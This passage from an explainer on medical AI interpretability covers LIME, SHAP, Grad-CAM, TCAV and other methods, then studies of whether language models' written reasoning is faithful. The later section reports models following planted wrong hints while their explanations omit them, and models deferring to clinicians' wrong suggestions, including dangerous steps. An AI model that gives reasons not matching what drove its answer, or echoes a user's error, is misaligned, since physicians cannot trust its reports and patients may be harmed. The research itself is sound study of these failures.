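| | No infiltrate | Infiltrate |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 10% | 40% |
| Fever | 20% | 80% |

A patient has both fever and an infiltrate, so her risk is 80%. The altered copies can only have the other three combinations of these findings. If all four combinations are weighted equally, the linear model gives each finding its average effect. Fever adds 10 points without an infiltrate and 40 with one, an average of 25. An infiltrate adds 30 points without fever and 60 with it, an average of 45. The best-fitting constant is 2.5, so the surrogate predicts 2.5 + 25 + 45 = 72.5% for this patient.

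LIME would give the more distant copies less weight. The next table shows how the explanation changes with those weights, while the patient's own record always has a weight of 1. The table leaves out a penalty that, according to *BayLIME* (2020), LIME's standard program adds to keep the explanation's numbers small.

| Weight, one finding removed | Weight, both removed | Fever, points | Infiltrate, points | Surrogate's risk with both | Surrogate's risk with neither |
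|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 45 | 72.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 30 | 50 | 76.7% | −3.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 37.3 | 57.3 | 79.8% | −14.8% |

Every row uses the same patient and the same model, and only the weights differ. A physician who reads "fever: 25 points" or "fever: 37 points" does not see those weights.

The difference could matter to her if a nurse had recorded the fever by mistake. Without the fever, the model's estimate of her risk would be 40%, but a physician who subtracted 25 points from 80% would expect 55%. Giving the altered copies smaller weights brings the fever figure closer to the correct 40 points, but it also produces impossible negative risks for a patient with neither finding.

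No choice of weights can solve this, because the two findings interact and a linear surrogate has no interaction term. The exact formula is 10 + 10 for fever + 30 for an infiltrate + another 30 for having both. The fidelity score barely reflects the missing interaction, since R² is still 0.92 with equal weights.

### Where LIME goes wrong

Real models have many more findings, which makes the kernel width harder to choose. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about how to set it. *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that a slight change in width could greatly change LIME's numbers for a random forest.

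LIME can also give different explanations with the same settings, because it chooses the altered copies at random. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) dealt with this by running LIME 20 times for each patient. Repetition reduces the random variation, but if the width is badly chosen, the explanation would still be wrong.

Some of the altered copies may be medically impossible. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) explains that, for tabular records, LIME draws values from the range of the whole dataset, whichever patient it is explaining. If it draws each value separately, it may create a pregnant man or a patient whose diastolic blood pressure is higher than the systolic. The opaque model never learned from such patients, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but the surrogate still has to fit those outputs. TREPAN's invented patients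 have the same weakness. Developers can use real patients with similar records instead, but there may be few of these for someone with a rare disease.

Ribeiro and colleagues warned that no faithful linear explanation may exist if a model is highly non-linear even for inputs close to the patient's. They suggested estimating the fidelity of each explanation and showing it to the user. Fidelity can be low. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the model had an AUC of 0.91, but LIME's median R² was 0.545 and about one explanation in five scored below 0.5. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that the fidelity of linear surrogates fell steeply as the networks they imitated became more complex.

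More flexible surrogates can fit better, but they are harder to read. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) offers a demanding test of fit, comparing the surrogate with the opaque model on 50,000 artificial cases near the patient. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) explains how a system scores clinical concepts in retinal images, but its local surrogate is XGBoost, which is itself opaque. The surrogate's fidelity also depended on how the researchers measured distance between altered images.

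### Recent medical uses

Liu and Yang report the most detailed recent fidelity figures. They trained eight models on records from the International Stroke Trial and made three faulty copies of each, giving 32 in all. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, could query each model but not look inside it. It then wrote a surrogate formula for each, with an average R² of 0.976 on later patients. A conventional surrogate built by an analyst scored 0.959.

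The language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not take in such a formula at a glance. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with an average R² of 0.941. The typical gap between surrogate and network was 0.27 in log-odds, enough to change a predicted risk from 50% to 57%.

The language model also listed problems, and it found the planted fault in 69 of 72 attempts. But 15% of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check were not in the model being examined. A script written to look for these kinds of fault found all 24 planted faults. A developer who knows what to look for may therefore not need a language model, and any developer who uses one has to check every report.

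In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three older language models. They asked the models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 invented patients, then fitted a standard clinical equation to the answers. The equation included a multiplier for Black patients, an adjustment that medical societies have abandoned as scientifically unfounded. The fitted multiplier was 1.15 for GPT-4, 1.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.01 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a multiplier of 1.23, if a White patient's result is 55, a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine gets about 67. Physicians commonly use 60 as a threshold for chronic kidney disease, so the Black patient's disease might go unnoticed.

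This is a good use of a surrogate because the researchers had a specific suspicion and included a separate term for it in the equation. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding no sign of bias would not prove a model free of it.

Han and colleagues' evidence that the surrogates are good approximations is weaker. In a similar experiment on heart disease, the surrogates predicted heart attacks and strokes slightly better than standard risk scores in 357,113 people in the UK. This result measures the surrogates' accuracy rather than their fidelity to the language models. The language models' answers also clustered around certain values, while the surrogates gave smooth ranges of risk. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is if the surrogate replaces the language model. But a surrogate used to explain the language model fails to show that its answers cluster.

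### When the surrogate should replace the original

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that an explanation completely faithful to a model would make the model unnecessary. In practice, a surrogate can replace the original without matching it perfectly. If it is about as accurate on new patients, including those in rare and high-risk groups, the hospital should use it to make the diagnoses. The physician can then read the actual reasons for each output instead of an approximation.

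Developers should also compare the surrogate with a readable model trained directly on the diagnoses, because either may be better. TREPAN's tree beat the directly trained trees on heart disease. But *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports the opposite for a network that predicted medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92 but had an R² of only 0.67 against the real costs. A linear model trained on the real costs reached 0.78, and the network reached 0.87.

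A surrogate was unnecessary for the stroke data, as it is for many other tabular records. Logistic regression, which is already readable, had an AUC of 0.794 for both outcomes, while the neural networks had 0.791 and 0.789.

If the opaque model is clearly more accurate than any readable one, the hospital may have to keep it and use the surrogate only to look for faults. For each patient, the software can compare the two outputs and withhold the surrogate's explanation when they differ by more than a few points. If the surrogate is a tree, developers can also report its fidelity for each final branch, so physicians know for which patients the tree matches the model poorly.

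## Attributing a diagnosis to findings and image regions

Feature attribution divides one output among the inputs that produced it. If a model puts a patient's risk of pneumonia at 80%, an attribution shows how many percentage points came from her fever and how many came from her X-ray. LIME's weights are a kind of attribution, but they may not add up to the model's output. In the pneumonia example, LIME with equal weights accounted for a risk of 72.5% instead of 80%.

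### Shapley values

The best-known way to make the findings' contributions add up to the model's output comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff fairly among players who had earned it together. Researchers later applied his formula to models by treating the findings as players and the output as the payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called their version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

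The method adds the patient's findings to the model's input one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. The order can affect the size of these changes, so the method averages them over every possible order. The pneumonia model gave a risk of 10% with neither finding, 20% with fever alone, 40% with an infiltrate alone and 80% with both.

| Order | Points fever adds | Points infiltrate adds |
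|---|---|---|
| Fever, then infiltrate | 10 | 60 |
| Infiltrate, then fever | 40 | 30 |
| Average | 25 | 45 |

Fever gets 25 percentage points, the average of 10 and 40, and the infiltrate gets 45, the average of 30 and 60. Together they account for the 70-point difference between the baseline of 10% and the patient's 80%.

For any number of findings, the Shapley value of finding i is

φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

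Here d is the number of findings, S is any set of findings that excludes i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output given only the findings in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the findings in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in output when i is added to S. With two findings, the share is always 1/2.

Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions: the contributions add up to the total, findings with interchangeable effects get equal credit, a finding that never changes the output gets zero, and the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of the two models' attributions.

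These rules are reasonable for sharing money, but they don't guarantee that a physician can work out what the model's output would be without a given finding. The model adds an extra 30 points when both findings are present, and the formula splits those points equally between them. As with LIME, a physician therefore can't subtract fever's 25 points to find the model's output without fever.

### How SHAP reduces the work

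An exact calculation requires the model's output for every combination of findings. Two findings have four combinations, but the 46 findings in the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes exact calculation as generally infeasible above 20 findings.

One solution is to try a random sample of orders. Another, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear surrogate to altered copies of the patient, as LIME does, but weights the copies to produce Shapley values. With ten findings, a copy that keeps one of them has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. Kernel SHAP also forces the surrogate to match the model exactly for the patient and the baseline. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly, even for models that combine many trees.

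If the model is a weighted sum and its findings are independent, no approximation is necessary. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives a finding's contribution as its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. For example, a previous seizure adds one point to the 2HELPS2B score. If 30% of patients have had one, the finding contributes 0.7 points for a patient who has and −0.3 for a patient who hasn't.

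### Choosing a baseline

An attribution always compares the patient with another patient, called the baseline. The calculation above used a baseline with neither finding, but the developer could have chosen a different one.

| Baseline | Baseline risk | Fever, points | Infiltrate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 10% | 25 | 45 |
| Fever only | 20% | 0 | 60 |
| Infiltrate only | 40% | 40 | 0 |
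| Average of one patient with each combination | 37.5% | 16.25 | 26.25 |

All four rows are correct for the same patient and the same model. Fever has an attribution of 0 in the second row because both patients have it. A physician who sees "fever: 0" without the baseline might wrongly conclude that the model ignores fever.

SHAP software usually compares the model's output for a patient with its average output for a group. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose SHAP values add up to −0.19, which makes her predicted risk about 36% lower than the "average" patient's. It warns that this average may not represent a typical clinical case. If half the group were nearly well and half gravely ill, the average would not resemble any actual patient. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) instead compares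 each patient with a reference individual, since a blood pressure reading may indicate risk only when it differs from typical values. For a physician, a healthy person of the same age and sex would often be a more useful baseline.

### When findings go together

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the program has to substitute a value. The marginal approach uses values from other patients without checking that they fit the findings it keeps. As with LIME, this can create impossible people, such as the never-married husband in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019). The conditional approach uses only values that are likely given the findings it keeps. This avoids impossible people but can credit a finding that the model never uses.

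Suppose a model uses only creatinine, and predicts a risk of 60% when creatinine is high and 10% when it is normal. Half the patients have high creatinine, and those same patients also have high urea. The average risk is 35%, so for a patient with high values, there are 25 percentage points to divide between the two findings. The marginal approach assigns all 25 to creatinine. In the conditional approach, each finding gets 12.5, because knowing the patient's urea is enough to infer her creatinine.

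*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the marginal approach as "true to the model" and the conditional approach as "true to the data". *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the marginal approach by distinguishing a program's inputs from the patient's real characteristics. An explanation of the program should describe what happens when somebody changes its inputs.

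This makes the marginal approach better for finding shortcuts. In the portable scanner example, the conditional approach might attribute part of the diagnosis to the patient being too ill to walk, which would partly hide the shortcut. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but suggested assuming independent findings to simplify the calculation. The standard software offers the marginal version, so a developer should state which version produced the SHAP values.

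### What a SHAP value does not show

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician using a model for heart disease. Her patient is 43, and his SHAP value for age is −0.22. She might conclude that similar patients have similar values. If a graph shows higher values for older patients, she might also conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older, and that predicted risk rises with age in general.

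All three conclusions can be false. In one of their examples, SHAP values for age rose across similar patients, but raising one patient's age and keeping his other findings fixed lowered his predicted risk. This can happen because the SHAP values of other findings, such as chest pain during exercise, may also depend on age.

Günther and colleagues propose adding an "explanation card" to the SHAP values. For the 50 most similar patients, the program changes the age, records how the output changes, and draws the largest and smallest changes as a band around the graph. If the band is wide, the physician should not use the graph to predict how a different age would change the output. For an additive model, SHAP values match the model's own curves, so the graph is accurate. SHAP is therefore easiest to interpret for models whose curves a physician could read directly without it.

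A clinician can conclude that the infiltrate contributed more than fever to this output, relative to the stated baseline, which is a good reason to check that the infiltrate is real. But the SHAP values don't establish that the infiltrate causes the disease or that treating it would lower the risk by 45 points. In the pneumonia records from the 1990s, asthma would probably have had a negative SHAP value. That value would have described the model correctly, even though asthma does not protect people from pneumonia.

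### Grad-CAM, step by step

A chest X-ray has too many pixels for a physician to read a number for each, so developers usually show the attribution as a heatmap. Grad-CAM is one of the most common methods in radiology. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where a particular pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe the following procedure:

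1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. In two networks they discuss, each map has 14 × 14 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate how quickly the score for the diagnosis would rise if the cell's value increased slightly. Average these slopes within each map to get one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace negative totals with zero.
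4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image, blending neighbouring cells, and lay it over the image in colour.

In an invented example, two maps have four cells each. The first has a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of −1.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Upper right | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
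| Lower right | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Only the upper right lights up. The upper left contains strong evidence *against* the diagnosis but looks the same as the lower left, which contains no evidence.

The heatmap is coarse because it is made from a grid of only 14 × 14 cells. If an X-ray covers 35 cm across, each cell is 2.5 cm wide, so the heatmap can't outline a 1 cm nodule. Blending the cells makes the coloured patch look more precise than it is. Earlier layers often have finer grids, but they tend to detect simpler patterns, such as edges. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between complex patterns and precise locations.

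A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a network's output, but not what the network detected there or why it mattered. Grad-CAM could locate a cat in a photograph, but Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that its map did not show why the network called it a "tiger cat". They combined Grad-CAM with a more detailed method that brought out the stripes and pointed ears. On an X-ray, a highlighted patch over the lower right lung might mean that the network detected an infiltrate, a chest drain or a difference in sharpness.

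If the heatmap is faithful, the physician may conclude that something in or near the coloured region raised the network's score, but not that the network detected what she sees there or that the rest of the lung is healthy. The heatmap's brightest point may also fall outside the lesion. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) cites a mammogram study in which Grad-CAM scored only 0.41 for placing that point inside the lesion experts had marked. The low score could mean that the heatmaps were wrong or that the network was using other parts of the image.

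### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients give a number for each pixel, so they can produce a finer map. The simplest pixel-level method calculates the slope of the output with respect to each pixel's brightness in the finished image, but this can miss important pixels. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's brightness increases from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a brightness of 2, the slope is zero, although the pixel accounts for the whole output.

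*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) solves this by starting from a baseline, usually a black image, and changing it into the real image in 20 to 300 small steps. The program averages each pixel's slope over all the steps and multiplies it by the pixel's total change in brightness. The results add up, apart from a small approximation error, to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of the lesions had positive values and the interiors negative ones, which suggests that the network was responding to the boundaries.

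If the baseline is a black image, a pixel that is already black does not change, so its attribution is always zero. A collapsed lung shows up on an X-ray partly as a dark area of air, and the network might rely on that darkness without the map highlighting it.

Integrated gradients can also differ from Shapley values. Suppose the output equals the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

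### The smallest change that would alter the diagnosis

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The EU court similarly suggested that a company might tell people how different data would have changed their result.

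Suppose a hospital treats patients whose pneumonia risk is at least 50%. The patient with fever and an infiltrate is above this threshold, but without either one of these findings she would fall below it and not be treated. A program that showed only one of these counterfactuals would leave out the other. The Shapley values would not show that treatment depends on both findings either, because they give the infiltrate nearly twice as many points as fever.

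For numerical findings, developers have to define the "smallest" change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that different scales are rarely comparable. A ten-year change in age might be larger or smaller than a half-unit change in creatinine. Developers can divide each change by how much the finding usually varies between patients, but this is still a choice, and it affects which explanation the physician sees.

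A counterfactual may also hold only for one exact set of values. If a model clears a patient when her potassium falls from 5.8 to 5.0, a physician would expect it to clear her at 4.8 too. Günther and colleagues show that complex models don't always behave this way. They recommend stating how far the other findings can change before the explanation fails.

A program can generate an altered version of an image that would get a different diagnosis. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* gives the example of a high-risk mammogram redrawn with a smaller or smoother lesion. The physician should compare the two images in full, because the program may also have changed something far from the lesion.

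A clinician may conclude that the model's output would change if its inputs changed as the explanation describes, but not that treating the finding would help the patient. Paracetamol might remove the fever and lower the predicted risk of pneumonia from 80% to 40% without treating the infection.

### Testing for a clinical concept

A radiologist may want to know whether a network uses a sign she can name, such as a spiky margin. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which tests for this without retraining the network.

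Researchers collect images that show the sign and a random set for comparison, then record the values that one layer of the network produces for each image. They train a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction that leads from the random images towards those with the sign is the concept vector. For each image with a given diagnosis, the program then calculates whether a small move in that direction would raise the diagnosis's score:

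sensitivity = slopes of the score · concept vector

Suppose the layer has two units, the slopes are (0.5, −0.2) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so strengthening the clinical sign would raise the score for this image. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive sensitivity, so it is 0.8 if 80 of 100 images have one.

Because even a meaningless collection of images produces a vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and rejected a concept if its scores did not differ consistently from 0.5.

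"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" applied its method to a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, signs that physicians use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of lesion more typical of grade 2. This was consistent with its known tendency to grade mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). A physician consulted for the study said she would like to tell the model to give that lesion less weight for grade 1. A heatmap could have highlighted the lesions in individual images, but it would not have shown this tendency across the whole group.

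TCAV has three weaknesses. It describes a group of patients, so a high score does not prove that the sign mattered for any particular patient. It counts only whether the effect is positive, so a sign that raises the model's output only slightly for every patient still gets a TCAV score of 1. The vector may represent something else that the example images share. If they all came from one clinic's camera, the test might detect the model's sensitivity to that camera instead of to the sign.

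Concept-based explanations may still be useful to clinicians. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) link them to better results in several studies but consider the evidence fragile.

### Findings that guarantee an output

An abductive explanation is a set of the patient's findings that guarantees the model's diagnosis and would no longer guarantee it if any finding were removed from the set. Any other patient with the same values for those findings would get the same diagnosis, whatever their other findings were.

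With a threshold of 50%, the explanation for the pneumonia patient contains both fever and the infiltrate, because neither is enough alone. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 30%, the infiltrate alone would be enough, since the risk would be at least 40% with or without fever. A patient may have several such explanations. Someone with neither finding has two, the missing fever and the missing infiltrate, because either absence keeps the risk below 50% regardless of the other finding.

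A program can find an explanation by starting with all the findings and removing them one at a time. After each removal, it checks whether any combination of values for the removed findings would change the output. If so, it puts the last finding back. This is practical for a small model with yes-or-no findings, but much harder for a deep network that reads scans.

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, used abductive explanations to test whether models rely on critical symptoms, combinations of findings that justify a positive diagnosis by themselves. They counted a model's diagnosis as aligned with clinical reasoning only if the patient's other findings alone did not guarantee the same output. They tested logistic regression, a similar linear model and a single-layer network.

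All three models gave the expected diagnosis to every patient with the critical combination, so accuracy alone would not have shown that their alignment differed between the two datasets. On the breast cancer data, the best model was aligned for only about 14% of the 180 patients. On the heart disease data, misalignment among 37 patients ranged from less than 6% for the best model to about 14% for the network.

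But the results provide little evidence about real clinical reasoning, because Sonna and Grastien took the critical combinations from the training data instead of asking physicians. The breast cancer labels also appear to be reversed. The dataset contains 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones, yet the paper counts 357 positive cases. The method still works with reversed labels, but the resulting rules are unsuitable for diagnosing patients.

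The test is also very strict. A patient may have two separate sets of findings that each justify the diagnosis, and recognising both is not a flaw in a model. Sonna and Grastien therefore suggest a looser version, which requires at least one explanation to include the critical combination.

A physician may conclude that correcting a finding outside the set would not change the model's output. For example, if the explanation for a patient's diagnosis omits her potassium level, a laboratory error in that value would not affect the diagnosis. The diagnosis could still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only the model's output.

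### Matching the method to the question

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises physicians to start from the clinical question when choosing an explanation method. It also warns them against picking whichever explanation fits their own impression when two methods disagree.

| Question | Method | What the answer does not show |
|---|---|---|
| How much did each finding contribute, compared with a stated baseline? | Shapley values (SHAP) | What the output would be without one finding |
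| Which region of the image raised the score? | Grad-CAM | What the network detected there |
| Which pixels moved the score away from the baseline's? | Integrated gradients | What pattern the pixels form, or why it matters |
| What is the smallest change that would alter the diagnosis? | Counterfactual explanation | Whether making that change would help the patient |
| Is the network sensitive to a named clinical sign? | TCAV | Whether the sign mattered for one particular patient |
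| Which findings are enough to guarantee this output? | Abductive explanation | Whether the output is correct |

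## Judging the reasons that language models write

Language models can now diagnose from a case description or a scan and explain the diagnosis in plain words. This explanation comes from the same model that made the diagnosis, unlike a SHAP value or a heatmap. It reads like a colleague's reasoning but may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### How a model writes its reasons

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it uses the case and everything it has written so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, then picks one. Developers can prompt or train it to write several steps of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a diagnosis.

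Written steps can help because the model can use them like a notepad. Suppose a drug dose depends on kidney function, which depends on creatinine, age and weight. Once the model has written down the kidney function, it can use that figure to work out the dose. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested models on tasks that require step-by-step calculation. The models did no better than chance without written steps. Larger models generally relied on their steps more. The benefit for diagnosis is less clear. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, DeepSeek's reasoning model got full marks on 30 of 47 hospital cases, and its ordinary model got full marks on 28. The differences among the seven models tested were not statistically significant.

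The written steps may also have no effect on the answer. The model still has the original case when it produces the diagnosis, so it can work directly from that. For example, its internal calculations may already favour pneumonia before it writes the first step.

Training does not ensure that the reasoning steps are faithful. In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a CT-reading model on radiologists' recorded commentaries and on synthetic commentaries based on existing reports. They then rewarded it for naming the right abnormalities and following the report format, but not for describing its own calculations. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) created training examples by giving a model the correct answer and having it write reasoning that led to it. A model trained on such examples may learn to justify answers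 rather than work them out.

Physicians may not see the full chain either, because products may hide it or show a summary written by a smaller model (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*).

### Inserting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but its explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has left out what changed the answer.

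In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tried this on three commercial models with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Followed a wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

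The hint stated which option was correct, so the models may have been deferring to the user, but their explanations should still have mentioned it. A physician reading most of these explanations would have seen medical reasons for a wrong answer and no mention of the hint. Claude mentioned the hint far more often than the other models did but followed it about as often.

Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler cue. They gave the models sample questions whose correct answer was always option B, but this had little effect on the models' answers. They also describe MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark with seven kinds of hint. No model tested on it combined strong performance with safe handling of the hints.

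In practice, a hint might come from an old referral letter the model retrieves. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with public weights. Their reasoning acknowledged some cues but not others, depending on how explicit the cue was and whether it came from the user's message or from a tool, such as an email search. Hospitals that test a model should therefore put hints in retrieved records as well as in the physician's question.

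### Altering the reasoning or the patient

Testers can also damage the chain and see whether the answer changes. Xu, Gao and colleagues did this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), using 14 models and four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. They cut chains short, deleted steps or replaced key words, then had the model continue from the altered text. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. In nine models that they also tested without a chain, accuracy typically differed by only 0.4 points.

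The reasoning chains were therefore mostly unnecessary for these questions. The test doesn't prove that the models ignored them, because each model still had the question as input and might have corrected the damaged reasoning as it continued.

Xu and colleagues also changed details of the patient, such as age, sex, the severity of a condition or whether the patient had a fever. They then checked whether the chain mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. These are the results for the 11 models whose chains they could examine:

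| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% is less alarming than it looks, because a good explanation can omit a detail that doesn't matter, and two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions agreed that almost none clearly needed a different answer. But some chains did get the case wrong. When the researchers changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", one model's chain still discussed the acute form.

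The 16.6% is more worrying because in these cases the edit changed the answer and a reader could not tell from the chain. Both clinicians judged 10 of 75 changed answers harmful. In one case, changing a demographic detail led a model to treat signs resembling sepsis as non-urgent.

Xu and colleagues call the chains "decorative", meaning that they don't determine the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling them unfaithful, which would mean that they misdescribe what determined the answer. Most of the models were small and are now old, so these rates may not apply to current models.

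Afolabi and colleagues instead required each reasoning step to quote a fact from the question, then blanked out that fact. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This low rate is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because removing one of five findings that point to appendicitis should not change the diagnosis. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning and notes that this test covers only multiple-choice questions.

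Testers can check whether a model relies on a scan by removing the image. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found that one chest X-ray model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. If such a model cites a shadow on the lung, the shadow is unlikely to be the reason for its answer.

### Right diagnoses with wrong reasoning

A correct diagnosis doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a medical model that was 95% accurate even though 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) converted models' reasoning into diagrams of findings, diagnoses and the links between them. Two models' diagrams were about as similar when both models were right (0.488) as when both were wrong (0.484). The study also found no evidence that models reasoned consistently across similar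 cases.

In a 2025 study that Afolabi and colleagues summarise, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". Every model's accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that the models had partly been recognising familiar answers.

Wrong reasoning can also look thorough. In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians rated the explanations a model gave when it predicted hospital readmission from discharge notes. The explanations averaged 3.93 out of 5 for reasoning and completeness but 2.80 for clinical accuracy and safety.

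### When the physician supplies the hint

A physician who mentions her opinion may give the model a hint. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, March 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases, running each case 20 times. Each model first worked alone, then received a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, with instructions to do its own analysis.

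When an expert's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. Some of this gain probably came from copying. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often.

The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps. On average, a model repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs. Keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced this to 5.3%, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful recommendations. Saying that the clinician was unsure restored most or all of the lost diagnostic accuracy in three models, but did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

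Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on did so 6–7% of the time, but when its own diagnosis was wrong, it accepted a correct argument only about 27% of the time.

If a physician tells a language model that she suspects a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and it produces a well-argued case for one, it may only be repeating her opinion. For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend that physicians get the model's diagnosis before sharing their own.

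### Whether visible reasoning encourages deference

In a conceptual paper from November 2026, Lack and colleagues argued that seeing a model's reasoning can lead people to defer to it. They think that phrases resembling human deliberation make a model look like a thinking being. People who also believe that machines are more objective or intelligent than they are may then let the model's judgement replace their own. They don't claim that this always happens, and they cite a 2026 dermatology experiment in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did.

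Experiments outside medicine offer some indirect support. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a fact-checking study, found that people who trusted the system more used its explanations somewhat more often, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less. These are only correlations, and distrust may have led people to check the evidence.

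*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial with 50 experts in data analysis. A coin flip determined which of two defensible options an AI agent would argue for, and the experts chose that option 86% of the time. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The trial suggests that a physician's written justification may be poor evidence that she judged the case independently, though it did not compare visible with hidden reasoning.

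### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a prominent system that shows its steps. In *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, Revell (2026) describes it as simulating a panel of clinical experts. The panel proposes diagnoses, debates them and orders tests, considering each test's cost and likely findings.

The peer-reviewed results appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives these figures:

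| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
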